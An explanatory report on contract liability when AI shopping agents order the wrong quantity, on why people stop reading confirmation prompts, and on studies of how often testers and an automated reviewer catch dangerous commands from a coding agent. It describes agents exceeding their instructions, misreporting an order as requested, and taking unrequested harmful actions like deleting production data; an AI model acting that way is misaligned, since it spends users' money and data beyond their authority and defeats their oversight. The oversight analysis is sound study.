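If the user types 100 instead of 10 and the agent orders 100, an individual has made the error, but it is less clear whether the individual made it "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The merchant can argue that the user dealt only with the user's own software, which then dealt with the shop. The user can reply that the drafters regard electronic agents as tools, and that ordering through an AI agent is dealing with the shop just as much as ordering through a browser is. The user's argument seems better when the agent simply passes on the number, but it is weaker when the user gives a general instruction and the agent chooses the shop, product and time of purchase.

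The user must also have had no opportunity to correct the error. Suppose the shop's system sends the agent a summary showing 100 boxes and $2,400, and the agent accepts it without showing it to anyone. The merchant will argue that it provided an opportunity and that the user chose a tool that did not use it. But the drafters' example of an opportunity is a confirmation screen provided "to the individual", and a summary that only software reads does not fit that example well.

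The statute also fits the reverse case poorly, where the shop provides no confirmation but the agent's provider shows the user the quantity and total and asks for approval. Section 10(2) applies only if the other person's electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, and here the shop's system gave none. A user who approved "100 boxes, $2,400" could rely on that wording to withdraw, though a court would probably have little sympathy.

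If the user types 10 and the agent misreads it as 100, section 10(2) probably does not apply, because the error is the agent's. The same is true if the agent exceeds its instructions by buying 100 boxes to get a bulk discount, because the user made no error in dealing with the shop. The user may have a better argument under other law if the merchant could see the limits of the agent's authority. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that let merchants see what an agent has permission to buy. A merchant that receives a limit of 10 boxes and accepts an order for 100 can't easily claim it didn't know the order exceeded the agent's authority.

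When the agent orders 10 boxes and the merchant's system records 100, the office's position depends on when the quantity changed. If the merchant's system changed it after the agent submitted the order, the office can say that it never agreed to buy 100, and the merchant's own logs should support that. If the system changed it earlier, the agent may have received a checkout for 100 and submitted it. The merchant can then argue that it offered 100 boxes and that the office accepted through its agent.

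| Fault | Who or what made the error | Does UETA section 10(2) apply? | What else the user can try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input error | The user | Perhaps, if the user was dealing with the merchant's system through the agent | The law of mistake |
| Agent error | The user's AI agent | Probably not | An agreed security procedure, the law of mistake, or a claim against the provider |
| Overreach | The user's AI agent | Probably not | The same, with a stronger case if the merchant could see the agent's limits |
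| Alteration by the merchant's system | The merchant's software | No | An argument that the user never agreed to 100, an agreed security procedure, or the law of mistake |

An agreed security procedure can help because section 10(1) covers machine errors as well as human ones. If the merchant has agreed to repeat each order back but ships 100 boxes without doing so, the office may be able to avoid the order. But if the merchant repeats the order and the agent approves it without comparing it with the user's instruction, the office, not the merchant, has failed to follow the procedure.

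Most shoppers have never agreed on such a procedure with a shop. Merchants and agent providers that use a shared protocol might have agreed on something similar, but it is unclear whether their technical arrangements count as an agreement between buyer and seller.

### The UN's rule for unexpected actions

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, deals more directly with mistakes by a party's own system. It is a template for national legislatures and has no legal force until one enacts it.

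Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the law that this is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. The user need not know about each step the system takes. If an office tells an agent to buy paper, the purchase would normally be attributed to the office, even if another company runs the agent.

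Article 7 also prevents a user from escaping attribution just because the outcome was unexpected. A separate provision, Article 8, determines whether the other party may rely on an unexpected action. It bars the merchant from relying on the action if two conditions hold:

- The party to which the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
- The merchant knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this party did not expect it.

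UNCITRAL wrote Article 8 mainly for AI systems that behave unpredictably, but it also covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties. It doesn't cover typing mistakes by people, which the earlier UN convention covers. So if an office manager types 100 by mistake, Article 8 doesn't apply, but it may apply if the manager types 10 and the agent orders 100. Unlike the input-error rules, Article 8 doesn't depend on whether the merchant offered a chance to correct the order.

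A court would judge the first condition by what the office could reasonably have expected, not by what the manager actually had in mind. During the drafting, delegates described an unexpected action as one that would have led the party to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. An order for ten times the intended quantity would seem to qualify. The merchant might reply that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes, particularly if the provider warned the user about them. According to the guide, information about a system can be relevant, but users may not understand it well enough for it to be decisive.

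The second condition will be harder to meet. A large order from a new customer gives a paper merchant no reason to suspect a mistake. The office has a better case if it has bought 10 boxes from the same merchant every month for two years. Its case is better still if the agent's order included the note "ten boxes" but had 100 in the quantity field. The merchant would then have had evidence of the mistake, but a court would still have to decide whether merchants should check notes that their software normally ignores.

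Buyers cannot always rely on Article 8. UNCITRAL made it optional after some delegates worried that it would interfere with national contract law, so legislatures may leave it out. The parties can also agree to exclude it, and a merchant could try to exclude it through its standard terms. Where Article 8 does not apply, the guide's starting point is that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does.

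### When the merchant should have known

The law of mistake in many legal systems already contains a similar test. For the US, the Stanford Law School article sets out the rule in section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. A party can be released from a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, had a material effect that harmed that party, and was not a risk that party bore. Either the other party must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, meaning extremely unfair.

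The article applies this to an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. The hotel would ordinarily have no reason to suspect a mistake. But if the agent left a note with the booking that mentioned the conference in Texas, the customer could argue that the hotel should have noticed.

Even then, the customer might lose on the risk requirement. The provider's terms may put the risk of mistakes on the customer, or a court might decide that people accept some risk of error by letting an AI agent buy things. If courts applied that view broadly, the law of mistake would be of little use to users of AI agents. A more moderate approach would hold users to orders that result from ordinary misreadings but release them when the merchant had clear evidence of a mistake. The office that receives 100 boxes probably can't rely on unfairness alone, since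 $2,400 is a normal price for that much paper.

Courts also have to decide what a merchant "knew" when no employee saw the order. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned cryptocurrency trades made by the parties' algorithms. Quoine ran an exchange, and B2C2 traded on it. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) describes how a serious logic error in Quoine's software gave B2C2 a windfall. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades without B2C2's consent, according to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020). B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades were void or voidable for mistake.

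The majority rejected that defense and held Quoine liable for breach of contract. It looked at the knowledge of the programmer whose algorithm had made the offers. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the defense required the programmer to have had actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and to have acted to take advantage of the mistake. The court considered what the programmer knew at any time from the programming until the contract was formed, whereas the trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software.

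One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have set a contract aside if a fundamental error would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances. It did not matter to him when the error would have become obvious.

The paper buyer would find it very hard to meet the majority's test. Whoever programmed the shop's checkout had no reason to think that only a mistaken customer would order 100 boxes, because schools and large offices do so deliberately. The longer period could matter, though, if the merchant learns that its listing, which mentions ten reams to a box, regularly causes AI agents to order ten times too much. If it then leaves the listing unchanged to profit from the extra sales, a buyer could argue that the merchant knew of the mistake and exploited it. Mance's approach would help a buyer whose order was obviously absurd,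 such as 100,000 boxes for a small apartment, but would do little for one who ordered 100.

The case also has limits as a guide to AI agents. It is not binding in the US, and Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that the case concerned deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. A programmer's knowledge is a good guide to how such a program will behave, but a weaker guide to how an agent built on a language model will behave. This difference may not matter much for the order of paper, because the relevant knowledge is the merchant's and many shops use conventional checkout software. It would matter if the merchant also used an AI agent that could read the buyer's note and negotiate the quantity.

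UNCITRAL considered a general rule for determining the state of mind of a party that uses an automated system. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation. The delegates left the rule out because national laws vary so much. Judges will therefore have to work out what a merchant knew when only its AI agent had read the order.

### Claims against the agent's provider

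If the merchant can hold the user to the purchase, the user may try to recover the loss from the provider. Proskauer expects courts to look first at the provider's terms of service. Providers of early AI devices typically disclaimed responsibility for what the product did, and some also required users to cover claims arising from its use. A court might refuse to enforce terms that are hidden or unconscionable, but a user can't count on that.

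Even if the terms don't bar a claim, the user still has to show that the provider did something wrong. In *Spotlight on agentic AI liability*, the law firm Bristows suggests that good industry practice might include testing for hallucinations, starting with tightly restricted agents, logging incidents and telling users about known limitations. The firm doubts that this standard requires an error-free agent. Under such a standard, proof that the agent changed a quantity from 10 to 100 would not be enough. Evidence that the provider knew its agent often misread quantities and did nothing about it would be much stronger.

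The position could be different if the provider had become the customer's legal agent, because legal agents owe duties of loyalty and care. The Stanford Law School article advises providers to think carefully about whether they want that role. Governments are also examining provider liability. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, uses a hypothetical case to compare liability for negligence with strict liability, under which a company can be liable without being at fault.

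### Drafts and proposals in 2026

Two legal bodies are working on rules for automated contracts, but neither has produced binding law. UNCITRAL's secretariat is combining the organization's texts on electronic commerce into one. UNCITRAL (2026) published a draft in May that places the rules on attribution, input errors and unexpected actions close together. A country that enacted all three would have one rule for a user who types 100 by mistake and another for an agent that changes 10 to 100. The draft mostly reuses existing wording, so a buyer whose agent made an error would still have to show that the merchant knew or should have known about it.

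At UNCITRAL's session in June and July, states supported continuing this work, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) by ICLRC, a research center that attended as an observer. The commission also told its secretariat to work with the European Law Institute (ELI) and others on model terms that businesses could put in their contracts without waiting for legislation.

A working draft of those terms already exists. The ELI's governing bodies have not approved it, and it covers only contracts between businesses. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, begin with the rule that each party bears the legal effects of what its automated system does. They then offer four versions of an exception for unexpected outcomes:

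- In option A, the party using the system isn't bound by an unexpected outcome.
- In option B, that party can promptly object to an outcome it could not reasonably have expected, and the two parties then review it and may agree to drop it.
- Option C also releases the party from an unexpected outcome, but it must promptly give notice that it does not want to be bound. It can instead choose to accept the outcome.
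- Option D likewise requires prompt notice, and makes clear that a party that fails to give it loses the exception.

The parties also choose what "unexpected" means. One proposed definition covers any action that "deviates from the parameters or objectives set by the user". An order for 100 items when the office had set a quantity of 10 would clearly meet this definition. Under option D, the office could then cancel by giving prompt notice, even if the merchant had no reason to suspect a mistake. That is much more generous than Article 8 of the Model Law, and merchants may be reluctant to accept it. They would probably prefer option B, which seems to leave the buyer bound unless the merchant agrees otherwise.

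The European Law Institute (ELI) has gone further for consumers. Its fellows adopted model rules on "digital assistants" on April 15, 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules are the institute's official recommendations, but they are not law. They separate the consumer's contract with the supplier of the assistant from the contract the consumer makes with a business through the assistant.

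The separation allows the rules to give the supplier its own duties. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* describes Article 6 as requiring suppliers to keep consumers in control. Suppliers can do this by having consumers confirm a transaction, giving them a chance to object, or letting them opt out entirely. Article 22 limits when a digital assistant's actions count as the consumer's. These rules come closer than UETA's text to what the Stanford and Future of Privacy Forum commentaries call for, because the company that designs the agent has to provide the means of control.

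In its *Position Paper DFA* (2025), the Portuguese consumer association DECO asks for specific rules on automated contracts in the Digital Fairness Act, an EU consumer-protection initiative. DECO argues that people who deal with chatbots and virtual assistants are often unaware that they have made a contract, and it calls for forms of explicit consent suited to digital environments.

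## Why people stop reading confirmations

Suppose the office's AI agent buys paper every other week and asks for approval each time. The office manager reads the first few prompts carefully and finds them correct. By the twentieth, she taps "Approve" without reading. If the agent then misreads 10 as 100, the prompt will show 100 boxes and $2,400, and she may well approve that too. This habit also matters legally, because a merchant's confirmation screen can defeat UETA's right to withdraw even if nobody reads it.

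*Confirmation fatigue* is the decline in attention that makes people approve prompts without examining them. Several things can cause it or be mistaken for it, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | What should help | What should help less |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation, a weaker response to something familiar | Showing the prompt less often or changing how it looks | Adding text to a prompt that looks the same |
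| Learning that prompts rarely reveal a problem | Dropping prompts for actions that are almost always right | A new design for the same false alarms |
| Haste to finish the main task | Asking when the user has time to decide | Extra clicks |
| A prompt that gives the user nothing to judge | Showing facts the user can check | Showing the same empty prompt less often |

Most of the evidence comes from before AI agents, from studies of browser warnings, consent dialogs and hospital software.

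### Habituation

According to the theory in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), the brain forms a model of a warning when people first see it and unconsciously compares later warnings with that model. If a new one matches, people rely on the memory and pay less attention to the screen, without deciding to. They can therefore miss a changed quantity in a confirmation because the box around it looks the same as before.

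In a brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual-processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning.

Vance and colleagues then scanned 15 people once a day for five days while tracking their eyes. Each session included 40 computer warnings, shown four times each among ordinary software screens. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others were *polymorphic*, meaning their appearance changed, for example with a red background or a zoom. Participants' eyes paused on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Attention fell more slowly for the polymorphic warnings.

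People can glance at a warning and still heed it, so the researchers also measured behavior on 102 students' own phones. Each weekday for three weeks, the students installed three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. They had passed a quiz on four permissions they must not accept, such as letting an app charge purchases to their credit card. At first, students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for one of these permissions. By the end, students who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%.

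Habituation may not explain the whole decline. The apps were harmless, so students who ignored a warning also learned that nothing bad happened. But this was true in both groups, and only the design differed, so the 21-point gap between them is good evidence that familiarity matters. After a break of a day or more, the odds that a student heeded a warning were about twice as high, although that estimate is imprecise.

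An older experiment more closely resembles the order for paper. As Vance and colleagues summarize it, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed online workers the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. Few people approve purchases at that pace, but an agent that asks about every small step could request approvals almost as often.

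People also carry habits from one program to another. For *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests, and button labels that stressed a voluntary choice, made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog resembled a software license agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. The researchers think people have seen so many agreements they must accept to continue that they now click through anything similar. If that is right, people may click through even an agent's first confirmation out of a habit they learned from other software.

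Changing how a notice looks doesn't always stop people from clicking out of habit. Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tried color highlighting, a social cue and a timer on website tracking notices, with 167 participants, and found no significant difference in which buttons people clicked, though a study of this size could miss modest effects of color or timing. Fewer people accepted tracking when the default was changed so that they had to opt in. If people are going to click out of habit, it makes sense to design confirmations so that the habitual click does little harm.

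### When almost every prompt is a false alarm

Ignoring prompts can also be a reasonable response to experience. Suppose an agent gets one order in 200 wrong and the user takes 15 seconds to check each one. Finding an error then takes 50 minutes of checking on average, which is worthwhile if a typical error costs $2,000 but not if it costs $5.

Users don't know the error rate in advance, so they estimate it from their own orders. If each order has an independent one in 200 chance of an error, about 78% of users will see none in their first 50 orders. Many of them will conclude that checking is pointless, including some whose next error will be expensive.

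Hospitals have had this problem for decades with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Doctors *override* an alert when they go ahead despite the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%.

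Many of these alerts didn't matter, which makes the rates less alarming. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed medical records and found that only 28 of 382 medication alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The study covered only 20 medications, chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share among all alerts was probably higher.

Suppose that 7 alerts in 100 matter. A doctor with perfect judgment would override 93 of them. A doctor who never read the alerts and heeded ten at random would override 90, and on average would catch fewer than one of the seven that mattered. Their override rates are nearly the same, so that measure can't distinguish an excellent reviewer from a useless one. The rate at which people approve an AI agent's actions has the same problem. The two doctors differ in their *catch rate*, the share of wrong or harmful actions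 that a reviewer refuses.

Several studies have asked experts to judge whether doctors were right to override each alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) compared 23 studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts, but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Doctors often explained that the patient had already tolerated the drug or that there was no reasonable alternative. These can be excellent reasons, and the software may not have had this information. Another common reason, "will monitor", is harder to interpret because it may describe a real plan or just be the easiest option to select.

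Researchers often use the term "alert fatigue" without a clear test for it. Ray and Wilson (2026) reviewed systematic reviews of alerts for physicians and describe the criteria for fatigue as poorly defined. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating an override with fatigue or unsafe care, since the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may know of an exception.

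Doctors do override alerts that matter. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at kidney-related drug alerts over three years. The researchers examined 289 overrides and judged only 85 appropriate. Prescribers who triggered 20 or fewer alerts overrode 70% of them on average, compared with 90.5% for those who triggered more. The higher rate among frequent recipients is consistent with both habituation and learning, though these prescribers may also have had different patients.

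When people stop reading confirmations because of false alarms, the remedy is to remove the false alarms. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records of earlier doses to find allergy alerts about drugs the patient has already taken safely. Making those alerts red or animated might get doctors to read them, but they would still be false alarms.

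### Haste

Most prompts appear while a person is trying to do something else, so the person may dismiss even a valid one. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, participants described quickly dismissing alerts that popped up as they opened a patient's chart. "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal", one explained, and updating the patient's resuscitation details was not a priority at that moment.

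A shopper who is about to pay has a specific goal. Adding an extra click to slow people down seems to do little. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. One kind of Firefox warning took three clicks to get past, and 84% of users who made the first two clicks also made the third. For warnings about malicious websites, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one, yet Chrome's users went ahead more often.

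Some kinds of friction may still help. Users can click a second time with no more thought than the first, but to re-enter a quantity they at least have to produce a number.

Better timing is the more natural remedy for haste, but the evidence for it here is weaker than the evidence for habituation. The hospital interviews show that people resent badly timed alerts. An experiment that showed the same alert at two moments and counted the errors people caught would be stronger evidence.

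### Prompts that give nothing to judge

Some people ignore prompts because they never found them useful, rather than because they grew tired of reading them. Older Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation so that users could cancel if the app asked for too much. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study. In a presentation of the results, Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported that 17.5% of survey respondents claimed to look at permissions. In the laboratory, 17% looked at them while installing an app, and 42% did not know that permissions existed.

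Browser warnings suggest that people respond to information if they can see it and use it. Browsers show an SSL warning when they can't verify a website's identity. Chrome's version described the specific fault in the main text. Akhawe and Felt found that users continued 57.4% of the time when the site's certificate had expired, compared with 81.8% when an unknown issuer had signed it. Firefox left the details to a later dialog, where users confirmed at similar rates, between 80% and 88%, for the most common faults. Akhawe and Felt infer that the dialog explained the faults badly, but users who had clicked that far may also have already decided to continue.

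If an AI agent asks only "Continue with checkout?", an office manager can't tell from the question whether the cart holds 10 boxes or 100. She will catch no more errors by reading it carefully than by approving without looking. Asking her less often would save time, but it wouldn't help her catch more errors.

### A $444 billion typing error

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's broker-dealer in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, so the system created a basket of 58 million units of a share index, worth $444 billion.

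The trader checked the size of the order, but in only one field, which normally showed the quantity multiplied by the price of the index. A data feed was down that morning, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. Traders could proceed without scrolling down, and this one clicked "Override soft warnings". The firm's *hard blocks*, limits that no trader could override, stopped $248 billion of the orders. A box headed "Final Trade Confirmation" then gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

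Further controls stopped or suspended many of the orders, but a trading algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes later. A desk covering for absent colleagues had received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and hadn't escalated them. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

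Habituation may have played a part, but the details point more clearly to other causes. Few people would work through 711 warnings, 18 at a time, in the middle of a trade. The soft warning about the total value should have been the most useful, but it gave no figure because of the missing data. Missing the error in the last confirmation is harder to excuse, since it showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. But by then the trader had seen the expected number and probably thought the check was done.

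Two pop-ups had failed to alert the trader to the mistake. The trader discovered it by looking at a separate risk system, which showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction, but by then it was too late to prevent the loss.

Although the trader had clicked to proceed, the FCA still faulted Citigroup for the pop-up's poor design and for letting traders override multiple warnings without reading them. It also found that a hard block on the basket's total value, which Citigroup's New York desk had had since 2013, would have prevented the incident. Financial firms have duties that a paper merchant doesn't, but the case shows that a regulator can consider how good a confirmation was as well as whether there was one.

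### Warnings that most people obey

It would be easy to conclude that people ignore all warnings. In fact, Akhawe and Felt found that most users heeded most of the browser warnings they studied in the spring and early summer of 2013. These are the shares of warnings that users clicked through to reach the website:

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
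| Phishing (the site may trick people into giving up passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't verify the site) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The data came from people who had agreed to share usage statistics. They may not be typical, but they were using their own computers for their own purposes, unlike the participants in earlier laboratory studies. In two of those studies, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through a similar Firefox SSL warning. In one of these studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to complete the task. Some of the pessimism about users therefore comes from how researchers tested them.

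The malware and phishing warnings plausibly succeeded because they were accurate. The list behind them had a negligible rate of false alarms, whereas an SSL warning often means only that someone has set up a website badly. Repetition seems less able to explain the difference. During the study, copies of Chrome that displayed any malware warnings averaged about 2.8 of them, compared with 3.7 for SSL warnings. That difference is small next to the gap in click-through rates, 23.2% versus 70.2%, although averages can hide a few users who saw a great many warnings.

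The gap between the two browsers' SSL warnings has several possible causes. Firefox could save a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behavior. Chrome also didn't let users bypass warnings on some important sites, and its figures excluded those warnings. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. The warnings' wording and pictures probably explain part of the rest. More people made the safe choice after Google redesigned Chrome's warning to steer them visually toward it.

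*(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website, in which the position of a consent notice and the way it presented the choices also changed how people responded. However, getting people to respond differently is easier than getting them to judge correctly. Making "Refuse" more prominent might stop more wrong orders, but it would probably stop more correct ones too.

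### How far this evidence applies to AI agents

The causes of inattention lie mostly in people and in how often prompts appear and what they say, so they should also apply when the prompts come from AI agents. Haste may be an even bigger problem with agents, since people use them to save time and reading prompts takes time. But the specific numbers don't carry over, so an 80% override rate in hospitals doesn't imply that shoppers will miss 80% of wrong orders.

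An agent's confirmations are easier to ignore than browser warnings because most shopping agents ask before every purchase, including the great majority that are correct, while a browser shows a malware warning only when it has a reason to suspect the site. A routine confirmation is more like a license agreement than a malware warning. In the phone experiment, over a third of the warnings named a forbidden permission. If an agent makes mistakes far less often than that, its user will get much less practice at refusing.

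Other differences favor the user. The office manager knows how much paper the office needs, whereas few people can judge whether a website's certificate is trustworthy. Her employer's money is at stake, and $2,400 is easy to compare with $240. She may also see only a couple of purchase prompts a month, so her attention has time to recover between them. A programmer whose agent asks permission for dozens of commands an hour doesn't get that rest, so findings about one kind of user may not hold for the other.

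Browser warnings also rely on a list of malicious sites that Google maintains, so the sites don't write their own warnings. An AI agent, however, may write the summary of its own order. If it misreads the requested quantity and repeats the error in the confirmation prompt, the manager might see "100 boxes, as requested". An attentive reader could still catch the mistake, but the false reassurance makes that harder.

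## How often people catch an AI agent's harmful actions

Browser warnings and hospital alerts help explain why someone might approve a wrong order without reading it, but measuring how often this happens with AI agents requires showing people a harmful action and counting how many refuse it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did this with 1,053 people, and about one in seven refused.

The test concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which runs commands on the user's computer. A single command can delete a folder or upload private files. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most subscriptions have started in "auto mode" instead. In this mode, a program called an *automated reviewer* checks the agent's actions and decides whether they may proceed without the user's approval.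 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites the test as one reason for the change.

### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew only that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

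Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
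| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting either a tester or the automated reviewer block a command would have stopped 943 commands in this test, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check would have been most useful.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the moment for the swap. If the timing wasn't random, part of the drop could reflect differences between testers, since someone who clicks quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner.

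Confirmation fatigue explains less of the failure than this drop suggests. Even early in a session, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command. If testers had kept catching it at that early rate, the overall catch rate would have risen from 13.6% to about 17%. Showing fewer prompts might prevent the drop, but most people would still miss the command.

### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

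The testers weren't risking their own files, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. Programmers working on their own projects would probably refuse harmful actions more often. But the testers also knew they were being watched, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The dangerous command was also one among many harmless ones. People seem to catch a larger share of bad actions when they are common. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, and people who reviewed every action refused about 60% of the bad ones. The two studies differ in other ways too, but a real agent's mistakes are presumably closer to one in dozens than to 7 in 18.

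The biggest gap in the comparison with the automated reviewer is that Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the reviewer refused during the study. A reviewer that refused every command would score 100% on this test and be useless. The 89% therefore shows that the automated reviewer catches dangerous commands, but not how much safe work it blocks.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code. It designed the comparison and published it in the announcement of the new default. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which makes the result a little more credible, but Anthropic hired the vendor. A replication by a group without a commercial interest would be very useful.

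Still, the catch rate would have to be much higher than 13.6% before anyone should rely on it. If people with a real stake caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half of them.

These findings don't transfer directly to shopping, because a tester has to understand what a line of code will do to recognize a dangerous command, while an office manager only has to remember that she wanted 10 boxes of paper. The study is evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, but it is less useful for estimating how often shoppers would miss a wrong quantity.

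### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many of them click reflexively. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't establish it, because even a perfect reviewer would approve almost every prompt if harmful commands are rare. Override rates couldn't establish it for doctors either.

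Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would catch about 3% of the harmful commands. The testers in the experiment caught 13.6%, which is clearly better, so at least some of them were reading the prompts. After 50 prompts they caught 5%, which is not much better than chance if they refused harmless commands about as often as ordinary users refuse prompts.

Users treat plans very differently from commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. This shows that users will reject an agent's proposals, but not that they read plans more attentively than commands. A plan leaves more room for disagreement, and a user may reject one just to have the work done another way. A plan is also written in ordinary language and describes something the user has an opinion about, which gives the user much more to judge than a line of code does. Both attention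 and the content of the request probably contribute to the difference in rejection rates.

Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions that control a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls running without prompts "unsafe in most situations".

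Some of these users may still be watching the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step but also interrupted it more often. Someone who approves everything but stops the agent when it goes wrong could be a better supervisor than someone who clicks through every prompt, and the approval rate would not reflect this difference.

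### Harm in sessions that were already under suspicion

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real work. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a business depends on.

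Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action at least that harmful which the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only sessions that the safety systems had already flagged as suspicious, so they don't show that one in 16 of all manually approved sessions ends in serious harm. The comparison between manual and auto mode also depends on how the systems flagged sessions. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious unrequested harm would turn up in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the order. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the published figures can't rule it out.

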